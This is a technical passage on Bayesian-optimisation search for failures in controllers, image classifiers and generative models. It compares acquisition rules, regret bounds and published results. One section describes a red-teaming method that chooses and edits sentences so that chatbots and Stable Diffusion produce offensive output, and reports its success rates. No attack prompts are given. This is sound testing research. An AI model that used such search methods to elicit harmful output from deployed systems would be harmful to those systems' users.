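When searching for a single failure, it only matters whether a score is below zero, whereas a search for the minimum also depends on how low the score could be. Suppose input A has a predicted score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and input B has a predicted score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of failing. LCB with κ = 2 gives bounds of −0.1 for A and −1 for B, so it selects B. The expected depth below zero is also ten times greater at B, but that is no reason for someone who needs only one counterexample to prefer it.

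If one run is left and the GP is right, PI with a target of zero is the best possible rule, because it maximises the chance that this run fails. It may not be the best with many runs left, because a run at B provides information about a large unexplored region. That information could help later runs find failures, but PI's score doesn't include this benefit. LCB, EI and PI all score only the next run, although the κσ(x) term in LCB indirectly rewards learning.

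After the first counterexample, the advantage shifts from PI to LCB. In a noise-free search, a known failure has a 100% probability of failing again, so PI with a target of zero repeats that run or stays right beside it. To continue the search, a tester has to change the target or the rule. LCB can be used unchanged when the goal is to find the lowest score.

Cai and colleagues formalised the search for a single input past a known threshold as good-action identification. A good action is any input whose score meets the threshold, which for failure search means a score of zero or below. They call the relaxed version of regret from the previous section lenient regret. In its simplest form, it is the number of runs that missed the threshold.

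Their limit on this number for GP-UCB follows from the earlier result that the regret of each run is at most 2κσ(x). In terms of failure search:

1. Suppose the lowest score is −Δ and a run passes. Its regret is then more than Δ.
2. Since the regret is at most 2κσ(x), σ(x) must have been more than Δ/(2κ) before the run. The search can therefore miss only where its uncertainty is still large.
3. Each such run uses up information. If the prior standard deviation is at most 1, the values of σ² just before any N of the runs add up to at most 2γ/log(1 + 1/σₙ²), where γ is the maximum information gain from N runs and σₙ is the noise level.
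4. If all N runs missed, this sum is more than NΔ²/(4κ²). The number of misses is therefore less than

   8κ²γ / (Δ² log(1 + 1/σₙ²)).

If κ grows during the search, the formula uses the largest value κ reaches. Step 3 uses the constant from Srinivas and colleagues. Cai and colleagues give a larger one, which loosens the limit but doesn't change the argument.

With κ = 2, a noise level of 0.1 and an information gain of 20, the limit is about 140 misses if the deepest failure lies one prior standard deviation below zero, and about 550 if it lies half as far below. These figures also assume that every score lies within 2σ(x) of its prediction, which a κ of 2 doesn't guarantee. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a tester with 200 runs will find a counterexample.

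For the squared exponential kernel, the number of misses in T runs grows only like a power of log T, whereas the usual bounds on cumulative regret grow at least like √T. Much of the difficulty in keeping ordinary regret low comes from locating the exact minimum, which a tester looking for any failure doesn't need to do. The dependence on the depth Δ is unavoidable in the worst case, however. Cai and colleagues prove that for any search rule there is some function on which the number of misses grows at least like σₙ²/Δ², with additional logarithmic factors.

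### Rules that use the failure line

LCB doesn't use the fact that failures start at zero. Cai and colleagues adapted several rules so that they do.

The "probability of being good" rule is probability of improvement (PI) with the threshold as its target, and "expected improvement over good" is the expected depth below zero. The two rules disagree in the example, where the second picks x = 1.0 because a failure there would probably be deeper. The second rule is therefore an odd choice for a tester who doesn't care about depth, although the extra exploration may help.

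A third rule, good-action search, aims to pick the next run that will, on average, leave the model with the highest probability that a good action exists. Computed exactly, this average is the same for every input, because it always equals the current probability. The ranking therefore comes entirely from the random samples used to approximate the calculation. This may help explain why the rule was slower in the experiments, though Cai and colleagues suggest that it explores too much.

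A variant of Thompson sampling draws a random function and, among the inputs where that function is past the threshold, runs the one closest to a fixed point. It did much better than the other rules on a function with its optimum at the fixed point, but significantly worse after the optimum was moved to the edge of the space. A tester could look for failures close to everyday use by choosing normal operating conditions as the fixed point. The default fixed point is the centre of the space, which would be a poor choice for requirements that fail at the corners.

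The last variant permanently discards any input whose lower bound is above zero. Cai and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they had to estimate the kernel, which makes discarding risky.

The first three rules were compared with GP-UCB, Thompson sampling, max-value entropy search, and the standard PI and EI, which use the best score so far as their target. Each search began with three random inputs and re-estimated the GP's settings every three rounds. There were 250 searches per function. On standard test functions, the threshold was set so that about 1% of the space was good. PI and EI with the threshold as their target were the most effective rules, but they were only slightly faster than the others.

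PI with the threshold had a clearer advantage on a task with three or four variables in which a robot pushes an object to a target. It also did best when tuning five settings of a machine-learning model. With noise added to the scores, its advantage was considerable on one test function and marginal on another.

Cai and colleagues also varied the threshold on a six-variable function, so that one input in 400, 100 or 50 was good. As good inputs became more common, all the rules became faster and the differences between them shrank. The robot arm described at the beginning falls between the first two cases, with failures in roughly 0.6% of the space.

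When Cai and colleagues set the failure threshold beyond the best value of a three-variable function, so that no failure existed, PI and EI aimed at that threshold still approached the optimum. For PI, the link with LCB suggests that this happens because κ* rises as σ(x) shrinks around the tested inputs and no failure is found, which sends the search elsewhere. The standard PI rule lacks this safeguard, and on the robot task a few of its searches got stuck at a very poor local optimum.

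These results conflict with PI's reputation. Akazaki and colleagues used PI with a target of zero for falsification in 2017, but noted that specialists regard the rule as "pure and impractical". This reputation may come partly from the usual version of PI, which targets the lowest score and so produces the tiny steps described above.

### What theory adds about Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has no constant to tune, but its guarantees against rare bad searches are weaker. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, prove this with an example of two inputs. The two scores have a correlation of ½, and the noise is as large as the prior standard deviation. The cumulative regret after T runs is then at least T/2 with probability at least c/T¹⁷, where c is a positive constant.

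In terms of failure search, the proof covers the case where the first input has an extremely low score and the second has a score at least 1 lower. The first input's score is so low that the search may pick that input in each of the first T/2 rounds and never discover that the second is better.

For 200 runs, T¹⁷ is about 10³⁹, so the example is no reason to avoid Thompson sampling in practice. Takeno and Iwazaki make the same point about the size of the exponent. The result matters for guarantees that must hold with high confidence. Their best general bound for Thompson sampling grows like 1/√δ, where δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% multiplies this bound by about 3.2. For LCB with 1,000 inputs and 200 runs, the same change raises the theoretical κ, and therefore the regret bound, by only about 6%.

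On average, Thompson sampling and GP-UCB are much closer. Takeno and Iwazaki also prove that, for Thompson sampling with the squared exponential kernel, the expected number of runs that miss by more than Δ grows no faster than a power of log T. The result for GP-UCB is of the same order. They describe regret guarantees for probability of improvement (PI), expected improvement (EI) and entropy search as an open problem.

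Their proof also removes the limit on dimension from Iwazaki's √T regret bound for Matérn kernels. For both rules, the new bound covers every Matérn kernel with smoothness above 2.

### Direct comparisons

Srinivas and colleagues compared GP-UCB with EI, PI, pure uncertainty sampling and pure exploitation. They used three kinds of data:

- The random functions on which they also tested smaller values of κ.
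- Temperatures from 46 sensors in a building, with 2,000 different functions to maximise and 46 rounds each.
- Traffic speeds from 357 highway sensors, with 900 repeats of 357 rounds. The goal was to find the slowest point, which resembles a search for the worst condition.

GP-UCB and EI clearly beat the other rules on the temperature data and didn't differ significantly from each other. On the random functions and the traffic data, PI did as well as both. For the temperature and traffic data, the kernel was fitted to two thirds of the measurements and the test functions came from the remaining third, so the model was much better than one a tester could fit to a handful of runs. The experiments also measured average regret, so they can't show which rule would have crossed a threshold first.

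The comparison by Ramezani and colleagues is closer to failure search. They ran LCB, Thompson sampling and two versions of PI inside TuRBO, a method that restricts the search to a region around the best input so far. The PI targets were 0 and −1, and LCB used their small κ, which stayed below 1 throughout. They repeated each search 20 times with up to 1,000 simulations and recorded how often it found a counterexample.

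Eleven of the requirements were hard, meaning that a simple alternation between corners and random points usually failed. Another 13 were easy for that method. The table gives average success rates. The middle column leaves out one hard requirement with 40 search variables.

| Rule | 11 hard requirements | 10 of the hard requirements | 13 easier requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
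| Thompson sampling | 75.9% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| PI, target −1 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| PI, target 0 | 69.5% | 76.5% | 71.5% |

LCB leads on both the hard and the easier requirements, and Ramezani and colleagues conclude that it is the best choice. On the easier requirements, it leads PI with a target of −1 by only about two percentage points. Its lead on the hard requirements comes from the one requirement omitted from the middle column, which LCB broke in 95% of the repeats, PI with a target of −1 in 60%, Thompson sampling in 45% and PI with a target of zero in none. Without that requirement, Thompson sampling is slightly ahead and all four rules are within 2.5 percentage points of each other. Even when it is included, 20 repeats per requirement are too few to separate LCB reliably from Thompson sampling.

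No rule was consistently best on the neural network that holds a magnet in the air. With three search variables, LCB succeeded in 15% of the repeats, Thompson sampling in 10% and each version of PI in 5%. With twelve variables and more freely shaped inputs, LCB was the worst of the four at 10%, and Thompson sampling was the best at 25%.

LCB was also the weakest on a requirement about a car's gears, with 25% against 45% for both Thompson sampling and PI with a target of zero. The gear is either right or wrong, so the score is flat almost everywhere. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling's randomness helps when the score provides no direction. But PI did just as well, and its formula contains no randomness, so randomness can't be the whole explanation.

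PI with a target of zero was the best rule for Cai and colleagues but the worst on the falsification benchmarks. Cai and colleagues searched the whole space with at most six variables, while the benchmarks have up to 40 and were searched with TuRBO, which already concentrates on the neighbourhood of the lowest score. A rule that favours exploitation may therefore leave TuRBO with too little exploration. The lower target did better in TuRBO, which fits this explanation because a lower target acts like a larger κ. Neither study tested the explanation directly.

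Comparisons from other uses of Bayesian optimisation also disagree about the winner:

- Stenger and colleagues report a benchmark on tuning ten simulated controllers, in which EI and max-value entropy search performed about equally and the confidence bound slightly worse.
- Cortes, Lefebvre and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-efficient adaptive calibration of quantum networks using Bayesian optimization*, found that LCB worked best for adjusting two or three settings of an optical experiment.
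- *LILO* (2025), which adds feedback in ordinary language to the search, found that EI and a confidence bound did better overall than Thompson sampling. Its κ was 0.5 or about 0.7, depending on how its software defines the constant.
- *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to Thompson sampling for Bayesian optimization* (2016) ran four rules for 50 evaluations on one test function. Thompson sampling and PI did better early on because they mostly exploited. EI and a confidence bound with κ = 2 explored more at first but found the optimum sooner.

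The rankings depend on the problem and each rule's settings, and the differences are mostly small. A tester will probably gain more from a better score or a better model than from replacing LCB with another sensible rule.

### Which rule for which goal

To find a single counterexample, PI with a target of zero is a good choice if there are only a few variables and the GP predicts held-out runs well. It needs no κ, and the experiments of Cai and colleagues support it. LCB with κ around 1 is safer when there are many variables or the tester is unsure about the prior mean, because errors that shift all predictions equally don't change which point it picks. The evidence for this advice is moderate at best, since it comes mainly from two studies with different methods and problems. A tester with several simulators can use PI on some and LCB on the others.

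LCB with κ around 2 and EI are both reasonable for finding the worst failure. This goal has been tested in more experiments than the other two, because finding the lowest score is the standard problem in Bayesian optimisation, but the experiments show no consistent winner. LCB is easier to use with noisy scores because, unlike EI, it doesn't depend on the lowest score so far. Max-value entropy search may do as well, but it takes more work to set up. Pure uncertainty sampling is a poor choice for finding the worst failure.

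The straddle rule has the clearest rationale for finding many different failures, because it samples along the edge of a failing region instead of returning to its deepest point. It can also find separate regions if κσ(x) is large enough to make it choose unexplored inputs. But Cai and colleagues point out that classifying the whole space is harder than finding one good input, so mapping the failing regions takes more runs than finding a single failure. This case for the straddle rule is based on its formula, since none of the comparisons above counted how many distinct failures each rule found. A tester can begin with LCB, which makes the same choices while all predicted scores are positive, and switch to the straddle rule after the first counterexample. The earlier runs remain useful because both rules use the same GP.

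## What the search has found in tests of networks

Researchers have used GP-guided searches to test controllers, image classifiers, and models that generate text or images. Two of the studies below choose inputs by LCB. Ghosh and colleagues tested controllers this way, and Duan and colleagues tested image classifiers. Shahrooei and colleagues used entropy search on controllers. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used expected improvement to test chatbots and an image generator. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested language models with a rule that uses the bound only as a filter.

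| Study | Rule | Search variables | Runs per search | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | LCB, κ not stated | 5 or 6 | 200 | A single GP, random sampling |
| Shahrooei and colleagues | Entropy search per unit of cost | 4, 5 or 7 | 25 to 35 | Costly simulator only, random sampling |
| Duan and colleagues | LCB, κ = 1 | 1, 4 or 16 | 10,000 per image | Three neuron-based tools, random choice |
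| Lee and colleagues | Expected improvement | 768 | 5,000 to 20,000 | Random sampling, language-model generators |
| Huang and colleagues | Highest σ(x) among possible failures | Up to about 3,000 | 100 | Random sampling, unguided generation |

None of these comparisons includes an acquisition rule other than LCB, so they mainly show how much a GP's guidance adds to random testing. The earlier results for the neural network that holds a magnet in the air are more direct evidence about LCB.

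### Learned controllers

Ghosh and colleagues tested three trained controllers in Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks, and repeated each search ten times. For the robot arm, the worst score found averaged −0.128 with a separate GP for each part of the requirement and −0.121 with a single GP for the combined score. The standard deviation between repeats was 0.0006 with separate GPs and 0.0042 with the single GP. Because the ten searches with separate GPs ended at almost the same score, they probably all reached the lowest score within the allowed ranges.

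The other two controllers drove the car in Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One controller had learned through proximal policy optimisation and the other through deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The search varied the car's starting position, starting speed, top speed and engine power, and the position of the goal. A run passed if the car reached the goal quickly, or if it stayed near its starting place and within a speed limit.

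On the first of these controllers, the average worst score was −0.54 with separate GPs, −0.39 with a single GP and −0.04 with random sampling. Yet the search with a single GP found fewer failures than random sampling. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the single GP modelling the score so badly that its choices were worse than random. They cite the worst scores as further evidence, but these contradict their argument, because −0.39 is a much more severe failure than −0.04.

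A misprint may be the reason. The paper gives the random result as −0.04379, with one more decimal than the other two averages, and −0.4379 would fit the argument. If −0.4379 is correct, separate GPs found failures about a quarter deeper than random sampling did, instead of twelve times deeper. The failure counts don't depend on this figure, and separate GPs found clearly more failures on both controllers. On the DDPG controller, the single GP and random sampling found similar numbers.

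The description of these experiments gives no value for κ. The paper's theorem contains a formula for κ, but the formula again depends on a bound on the RKHS norm for each part of the requirement.

In a further experiment with far more variables, a simulated car had to stop before an obstacle, and the search set the sensor's reading of the obstacle's position at each of 100 time steps. The controller was a linear formula, not a network. With 250 runs, LCB in all 100 dimensions found more failures than random sampling, and its worst score was −0.014, compared with −0.007 for random sampling. Compressing the 100 readings into fewer variables made the search less effective.

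The problem was probably easier than its size suggests, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the advice to use a standard GP search for up to about ten variables. If the sensor places the obstacle too far away, the car brakes too late, so raising almost any reading is likely to lower the score. A network that fails only under a particular combination of readings would be much harder to test in 100 dimensions.

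### Cheap and costly simulators

Shahrooei and colleagues tried to save runs on an accurate, costly simulator by doing some of the tests on a cheaper one. Their model links the two scores at each input x:

f_costly(x) = η f_cheap(x) + g(x).

The number η measures how strongly the simulators agree, and a separate GP models the gap g. The search estimates both from runs on the two simulators.

An invented example shows when a low-fidelity run is worthwhile. Suppose η is 1, the low-fidelity score has a prior standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise. If the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the high-fidelity score has a variance of 1.09, and a low-fidelity run at x removes 92% of it. If the gap has a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 10 and the same run removes only 10%. If a high-fidelity run takes five times as much compute, the low-fidelity run removes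 more variance per unit of compute in the first case but less in the second.

The acquisition rule makes a similar comparison. For each combination of input and simulator, it computes how much a run should reduce the entropy of the minimum's location, divides by the simulator's cost, and picks the combination with the highest result. A tester could also compute a lower confidence bound from this model's prediction of the costly score and use it to choose an input, but would need another rule to choose the simulator.

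The experiments tested trained controllers for three Gym tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (seven variables), Mountain Car (five) and landing a spacecraft (four). The searches ran for 30, 25 and 35 iterations, respectively, with 15 random seeds each. The low-fidelity simulator was a degraded copy of the accurate one. One version perturbed the state with random noise, and the other rounded it to two decimals. In cells below with two numbers, the first is for noise and the second for rounding.

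| Task | Fewer costly runs | Average worst score, both simulators | Costly simulator only | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 20%, 10% | −0.102, −0.102 | −0.099 | −0.098 |
| Mountain Car | 24%, 12% | −0.054, −0.054 | −0.051 | −0.042 |
| Spacecraft | 23%, 20% | −0.362, −0.492 | −0.551 | −0.291 |

The search still did at least three quarters of its runs on the original simulator. Shahrooei and colleagues set by hand the weight of a run on the noisy simulator, counting it as a fifth of an original run. With that weight, replacing 10 to 24% of the original runs reduces the total computation by about 8 to 19%. But a simulator with added noise takes about as long to run as the original, so these experiments saved little or no actual computing time.

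Saving compute also made the search less effective on the spacecraft task, where the search that used only the compute-intensive simulator found the worst failures. On the cart-and-pole task, random sampling came within about 4% of the worst score found by any search, so the task was too easy to show much about rare failures.

An extended study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024), set the cost ratio from measurements on the simulators. It leaves to future work how to correct the ratio during the search if it turns out to be wrong, and when to stop using the low-fidelity simulator altogether.

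### Image classifiers

The most detailed test of LCB on image classifiers is BayesWarp, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for small changes that alter the prediction:

1. Compute a saliency map, which estimates from the network's gradients how much each pixel matters to the prediction. Keep the top 10% of pixels, draw boxes around the clusters and merge boxes that overlap or lie close together. The boxes may cover at most 60% of the image.
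2. Lay a coarse grid over this region. Each cell holds one number, which the program adds to the pixels there, with smooth transitions between cells.
3. Pick a target class, beginning with the network's second choice for the original image.
4. Draw 32 random steps from the current grid values and take the one with the best confidence bound, with κ = 1.
5. Run the network on the changed image and record a failure if it predicts any class other than the original one. If the score has barely improved, add random noise to the image.
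6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the target's share of the 10,000 changes runs out, then return to the original image and pick the next target.

The search sets one number per grid cell, so it has one variable for MNIST (handwritten digits), four for CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 16 for ImageNet (larger photographs). An even split of the 10,000 changes would give each target class about 1,100 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 999 possible targets, so each would get only ten, which is too few to learn much about a function of 16 variables.

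BayesWarp maximises its objective, so it uses the GP-UCB form of the rule. If the network gives the target class a probability p and the original class a probability q, the objective is

λp − (1 − λ)q, with λ = p/(p + q).

The weight λ has no effect on Duan and colleagues' score. They describe it as gradually shifting the emphasis from weakening the original class to strengthening the target, but substituting λ gives (p² − q²)/(p + q), which equals p − q, the difference in probabilities. The score therefore has the drawback described earlier.

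An ordinary GP would also be too slow for 10,000 results, because it would have to invert a matrix with 100 million entries. BayesWarp uses a sparse GP, which summarises the results with a small set of representative points. It uses 64 to 256 points, so the matrix to invert has at most 256 rows.

The experiments used 100 starting images and two networks for each dataset. The rival tools, ADAPT, NSGen and SUNTest, choose changes according to the activity of the network's neurons. The experiments compared BayesWarp with two of them on each dataset. The table gives the average number of failures over five repetitions, using the version of BayesWarp that computes saliency with SmoothGrad. The last two columns are ablations, each missing one component. The figures for the rival tools are rounded.

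| Network | Dataset | Better rival tool | BayesWarp | Changes to the whole image | Random choice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | MNIST | 1,820 | 3,190.4 | 1,925.1 | 159.5 |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 1,650 | 3,828.9 | 2,088.4 | 191.4 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 4,120 | 4,752.0 | 2,580.6 | 237.6 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 4,090 | 5,264.6 | 3,106.1 | 263.2 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 4,630 | 5,754.1 | 2,685.3 | 287.7 |
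| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 4,390 | 5,604.2 | 2,914.2 | 280.2 |

BayesWarp found 15 to 29% more failures than the better rival method on the four larger networks, and about 1.8 and 2.3 times as many on the two small ones. Allowing changes anywhere in the image reduced the number of failures by 40 to 53%. Replacing the guided choice with random sampling reduced it much more, for example from 5,265 to 263 on ResNet18.

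The numbers behind that factor of 20 have an odd pattern. In all six rows, the count for random choice is 5% of the full count, to the last printed decimal. Six experiments on different networks and datasets are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, and the paper doesn't comment on the pattern. Someone should repeat the ablation before a tester relies on the factor as evidence for the guided search.

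Another puzzle in the MNIST results is that random choice found a failure for only 3% of the images on LeNet-4, compared with 47% for the full method. Better choices of the search variable can't easily explain this gap, because with only one variable, 10,000 uniform random draws would almost certainly hit any failing stretch that covers even 0.1% of the range. Some of BayesWarp's failures may come from the random noise in step 5, which the GP's grid variables don't record.

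Even if the ablation is correct, it provides little evidence about the effect of the confidence bound. Duan and colleagues varied the size of the region, the number of candidate steps, the grid and the number of representative points, but they kept κ at 1 and tried no other acquisition rule. A search that always took the step with the best predicted score, with no bonus for uncertainty, might have done just as well.

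Gradient descent is another missing comparison. BayesWarp already needs the network's gradients for its saliency maps, so it could also use them to raise p − q directly. The paper does include AutoAttack, an established set of attacks, but compares the methods only on the variety and realism of the failing images and their value for retraining, not on how many network runs each method needs to find a first failure.

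A failure in these tests is a changed prediction, which isn't always an error. If the changes to an image make a 3 look like an 8, the new prediction is correct. To check for this, Duan and colleagues used CLIP, a network that represents the content of images as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each failing image was to its original. The similarity was at least 0.8 for 71% of BayesWarp's failures and below 0.6 for 7%. This suggests most of the images kept their meaning, but nobody labelled them by hand.

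Retraining gives some evidence that the failures were useful. After further training on 1,000 of them, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by 0.44 percentage points for LeNet-5, 0.41 for ResNet18 and 0.74 for ResNet50. Retraining on AutoAttack's images instead lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

### Text and image generators

Sentences have no natural coordinates, so a GP can't model them directly. Lee and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The search then chose sentences from a fixed pool and sent them to the model under test. This is a form of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

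An automatic classifier scored each response for offensive content from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as a failure. The search began with 50 random sentences and then chose batches of ten by expected improvement. It subtracted a penalty from the score of any sentence that resembled the failures already found, and raised the penalty when the collection became too uniform. To limit computation, it fitted the GP to at most 1,000 results, spread widely over the embedding space. A second version of the method also replaced up to three words in each chosen sentence, using another GP to predict which replacements would work.

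The table shows the percentage of queries that produced a failure. BlenderBot is an open chatbot, Friend chat is a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, and Stable Diffusion generates images. The last column gives the best result from a language model that wrote new test sentences.

| Model and pool of sentences | Queries | Random | GP choice | GP choice with edits | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
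| BlenderBot, 1 million machine-written | 20,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | 12.0% |
| BlenderBot, 116,000 from ordinary dialogues | 20,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | 16.4% |
| BlenderBot, 63,000 from hostile dialogues | 20,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 52.6% |
| Friend chat, the same 63,000 | 5,000 | 10.7% | 40.4% | 64.2% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, 79,000 machine-written | 5,000 | 5.5% | 27.6% | 71.3% | 47.9% |

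The GP's choices beat random sampling in every row of the table, and word replacement helped even more. The language-model generators' results look better than they are because the generators learned from the tested model's responses to the entire pool, which took up to a million extra queries.

The 4.3% in the second row is also better than it looks, because a search that can't edit its inputs eventually runs out of failures to find. If 1.1% of the 116,000 sentences cause a failure, the pool contains about 1,280 failures. The search found roughly 860 of them, or two thirds, after trying 17% of the pool.

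A much simpler method, which tried the sentences that the classifier rated as most offensive and used no GP, did nearly as well in some cases. On the ordinary dialogues, 4.8% of its queries produced failures, the same as for a GP search that also had these ratings. On the million machine-written sentences, the GP search did better, with 12.4% against 7.8%.

The classifier decides which responses count as failures, so a search for high classifier scores may find responses that the classifier misjudges. Lee and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 500 randomly chosen test cases from the version with edits, for BlenderBot and the ordinary dialogues. The classifier had flagged 224 of these, and the raters agreed with 131 (58.5%). They also found 55 offensive exchanges that the classifier had missed, for a total of 186. They found 48 in a sample of the same size from each of two language-model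 generators. By human judgement, the guided search found about four times as many offensive exchanges as either generator, although many of the failures it reported were false alarms.

Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, searched for questions that a language model answers wrongly. They limited each search to 100 evaluations, which is much closer to what a tester can manage when each run takes a lot of resources. Their GP also works with embeddings. The full embeddings have 3,072 numbers each, but one experiment reduces them to 16.

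ProEval gives failures high scores, so its signs are reversed here to match LCB. Its rule keeps only the inputs whose lower confidence bound is at or below the failure line, then picks the one with the largest σ(x). The value of κ therefore affects which inputs are eligible but not how they are ranked. In the earlier example with four candidates and κ = 1, the bounds at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 are below zero. LCB picks 0.4, which has the lowest bound, while ProEval's rule picks 1.0, which has the largest σ(x). With κ = 0.1, all four bounds are above zero, so no input is eligible under ProEval's rule.

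The score is only right or wrong, so a GP would normally have no information to guide the search until the first failure. ProEval therefore learns the GP's prior from other models' results. If several models tend to fail the same two questions, a failure on one raises the predicted chance of failure on the other. Results from unrelated models can mislead the search, so the framework can group models by their answers to a reference benchmark and use only results from models that behave like the one under test.

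The main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. On StrategyQA, which contains yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the model wrongly answered 48% of the questions chosen by the rule and 17.3% of random ones. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the figures were 30% and 7%. The first failure came after three or four questions on average, compared with nine to twelve for random sampling. However, the failures found by the rule were less varied, with a diversity in embedding space of about 0.7, compared with 1.0 for random sampling.

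These comparisons don't separate the effect of the search from that of the prior. A tester with other models' results could, without searching, ask the questions that those models most often got wrong, but the experiments on existing questions compare the search only with random sampling.

A second set of experiments better isolates the GP's contribution. In these, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote new questions based on a few examples. When the GP's rule chose the examples, 40.3% of the new StrategyQA-style questions and 27.7% of the new mathematics problems produced failures. With random examples and the same instructions, the rates were 22.3% and 6.3%. With no examples, they were 30.3% and 7.3%, so the GP's advantage was much clearer in mathematics.

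The new questions have no official answers, so the test used Gemini 3 Pro's answers as the standard. Huang and colleagues solved 80 of the questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer on five of the other eight, so the test counted those five failures as passes.

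## How the search goes wrong and how to notice

A search guided by a Gaussian process can do worse than random testing, as the single GP did on one of the Mountain Car controllers. The scores alone rarely show why. For every run, the tester should also save the input, the predicted score μ and uncertainty σ just before the run, and the length-scale in use. These give a measure of how surprising each score y was:

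z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + σₙ²),

where σₙ is the noise level. If the model is right, the z values behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This holds even though the search picked the inputs itself, because each pick depends only on earlier results, which the prediction already includes. Of 40 runs, about two should have a z outside the range from −2 to 2. Six or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

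### A length-scale that is too long

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the length-scale as arguably the most important kind of model setting in practice. If the length-scale is too long, σ is too small between the tested inputs, and the search rules out failures there without testing for them.

The earlier driving controller scored 0.6 at x = 0.2 and 0.3 at x = 0.6. If the software uses a length-scale of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.2, the predicted standard deviation σ at x = 0.4 falls from 0.593 to 0.044. A score of −0.05 there would be 0.8 standard deviations below the prediction made with the correct length-scale, but 11 below the prediction made with the wrong one.

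With κ = 2, the search still runs x = 1.0 next. Suppose the score is 0.9, close to the correct model's prediction of 0.911. The wrong model predicted 0.213 with a σ of 0.295, so the score is 2.3 standard deviations above its prediction (z = 2.3). If the length-scale stays at 0.8, the lower bounds of all four candidates are now 0.3 or higher, and the search repeats the run at x = 0.6 until the budget runs out, even though the controller may still fail at x = 0.4.

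In a run log, this looks like a few large z values early on, followed by a cluster of runs around one passing input. The small z values within the cluster are not reassuring.

Fitting the length-scale to a few runs often causes this error. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, illustrate it with a function that is nearly straight except for one bump, which contains the optimum. Runs along the straight part suggest a long length-scale, and the usual kernels apply the same length-scale everywhere, so the model is too smooth at the bump. In their example, the 2σ band missed the true function even though they used a prior favouring short length-scales and averaged over many plausible values. A network that behaves smoothly in ordinary conditions and fails abruptly in a narrow region would produce a score with the same shape.

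Fitting a separate length-scale for each search variable, a common default, adds another problem. Suppose there are two variables and two runs, at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The runs have a correlation of 0.37 if both length-scales are 1, but also if the first is 0.71 and the second is infinite, so the data can't distinguish the two settings. At (0, 1), however, σ is 0.68 with equal length-scales and zero with the infinite one, which makes the second variable irrelevant. The search would then have no reason to test (0, 1).

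Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026) prove in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that this ambiguity is unavoidable with few runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and the likelihood depends on the length-scales only through the distance between the two runs in each pair. With more than 45 variables, some changes to the length-scales therefore have no effect on the likelihood. Tang and colleagues replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one and often got better results, even on functions whose variables had different length-scales. Separate length-scales did better when those differences were the strongest they tested. A shared length-scale is a sensible default for a short search if all variables are first rescaled to the same range.

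The search also biases its own data by choosing inputs close together. *Provably Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Estimation* (2023) corrects for this by adding runs on randomly chosen inputs. A tester could draw every tenth input at random, which would also check the model on inputs the search wouldn't choose.

Another remedy is to shorten the length-scale gradually during the search. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the search still reaches the optimum if the length-scale shrinks slowly enough. However, this method never returns to a longer length-scale, so *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) instead runs several searches with different length-scales side by side. In its experiment, maximum likelihood gave a length-scale that was too long, gradual shortening gave one that was too short, and the side-by-side searches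 came close to the best value. A simple way to imitate this is to use half the fitted length-scale when choosing one input in every few.

A length-scale that is too short wastes runs, but it doesn't hide failures the way one that is too long does. The search spreads out as if it had almost no data, and neighbouring runs return nearly equal scores although the model treats them as unrelated. A tester who is unsure should choose the shorter value.

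### Flat scores and sudden jumps

LCB did poorly for Ramezani and colleagues on a gear requirement that forbids one sequence of gears at set times. A run that differs from that sequence by one gear gets the same score as a run that is far from it.

If every score so far is equal and the simulator has no noise, maximum likelihood fitting fails. The likelihood keeps rising as the estimated standard deviation of the scores shrinks towards zero, so the fitted model predicts with certainty that every input will pass. The log then shows a column of identical scores and a fitted setting stuck at the software's limit. If the tester fixes the standard deviation instead, the search becomes pure exploration, as it does with yes/no outcomes.

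A jump in the score distorts the model in another way. Under the model, the scores of two inputs a tenth of a length-scale apart should differ by about 0.1 prior standard deviations. If one run passes with 1 and its neighbour fails with −1, and the prior standard deviation is 1, the difference is 20 times too large. The model can fit that difference only with a shorter length-scale everywhere or a higher noise level. A fitted noise level well above zero is therefore a warning sign when the simulator always returns the same score for the same input.

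Local models confine the damage to the neighbourhood of the jump. Khandait and colleagues describe Part-X, a method in the falsification competition that works roughly as follows:

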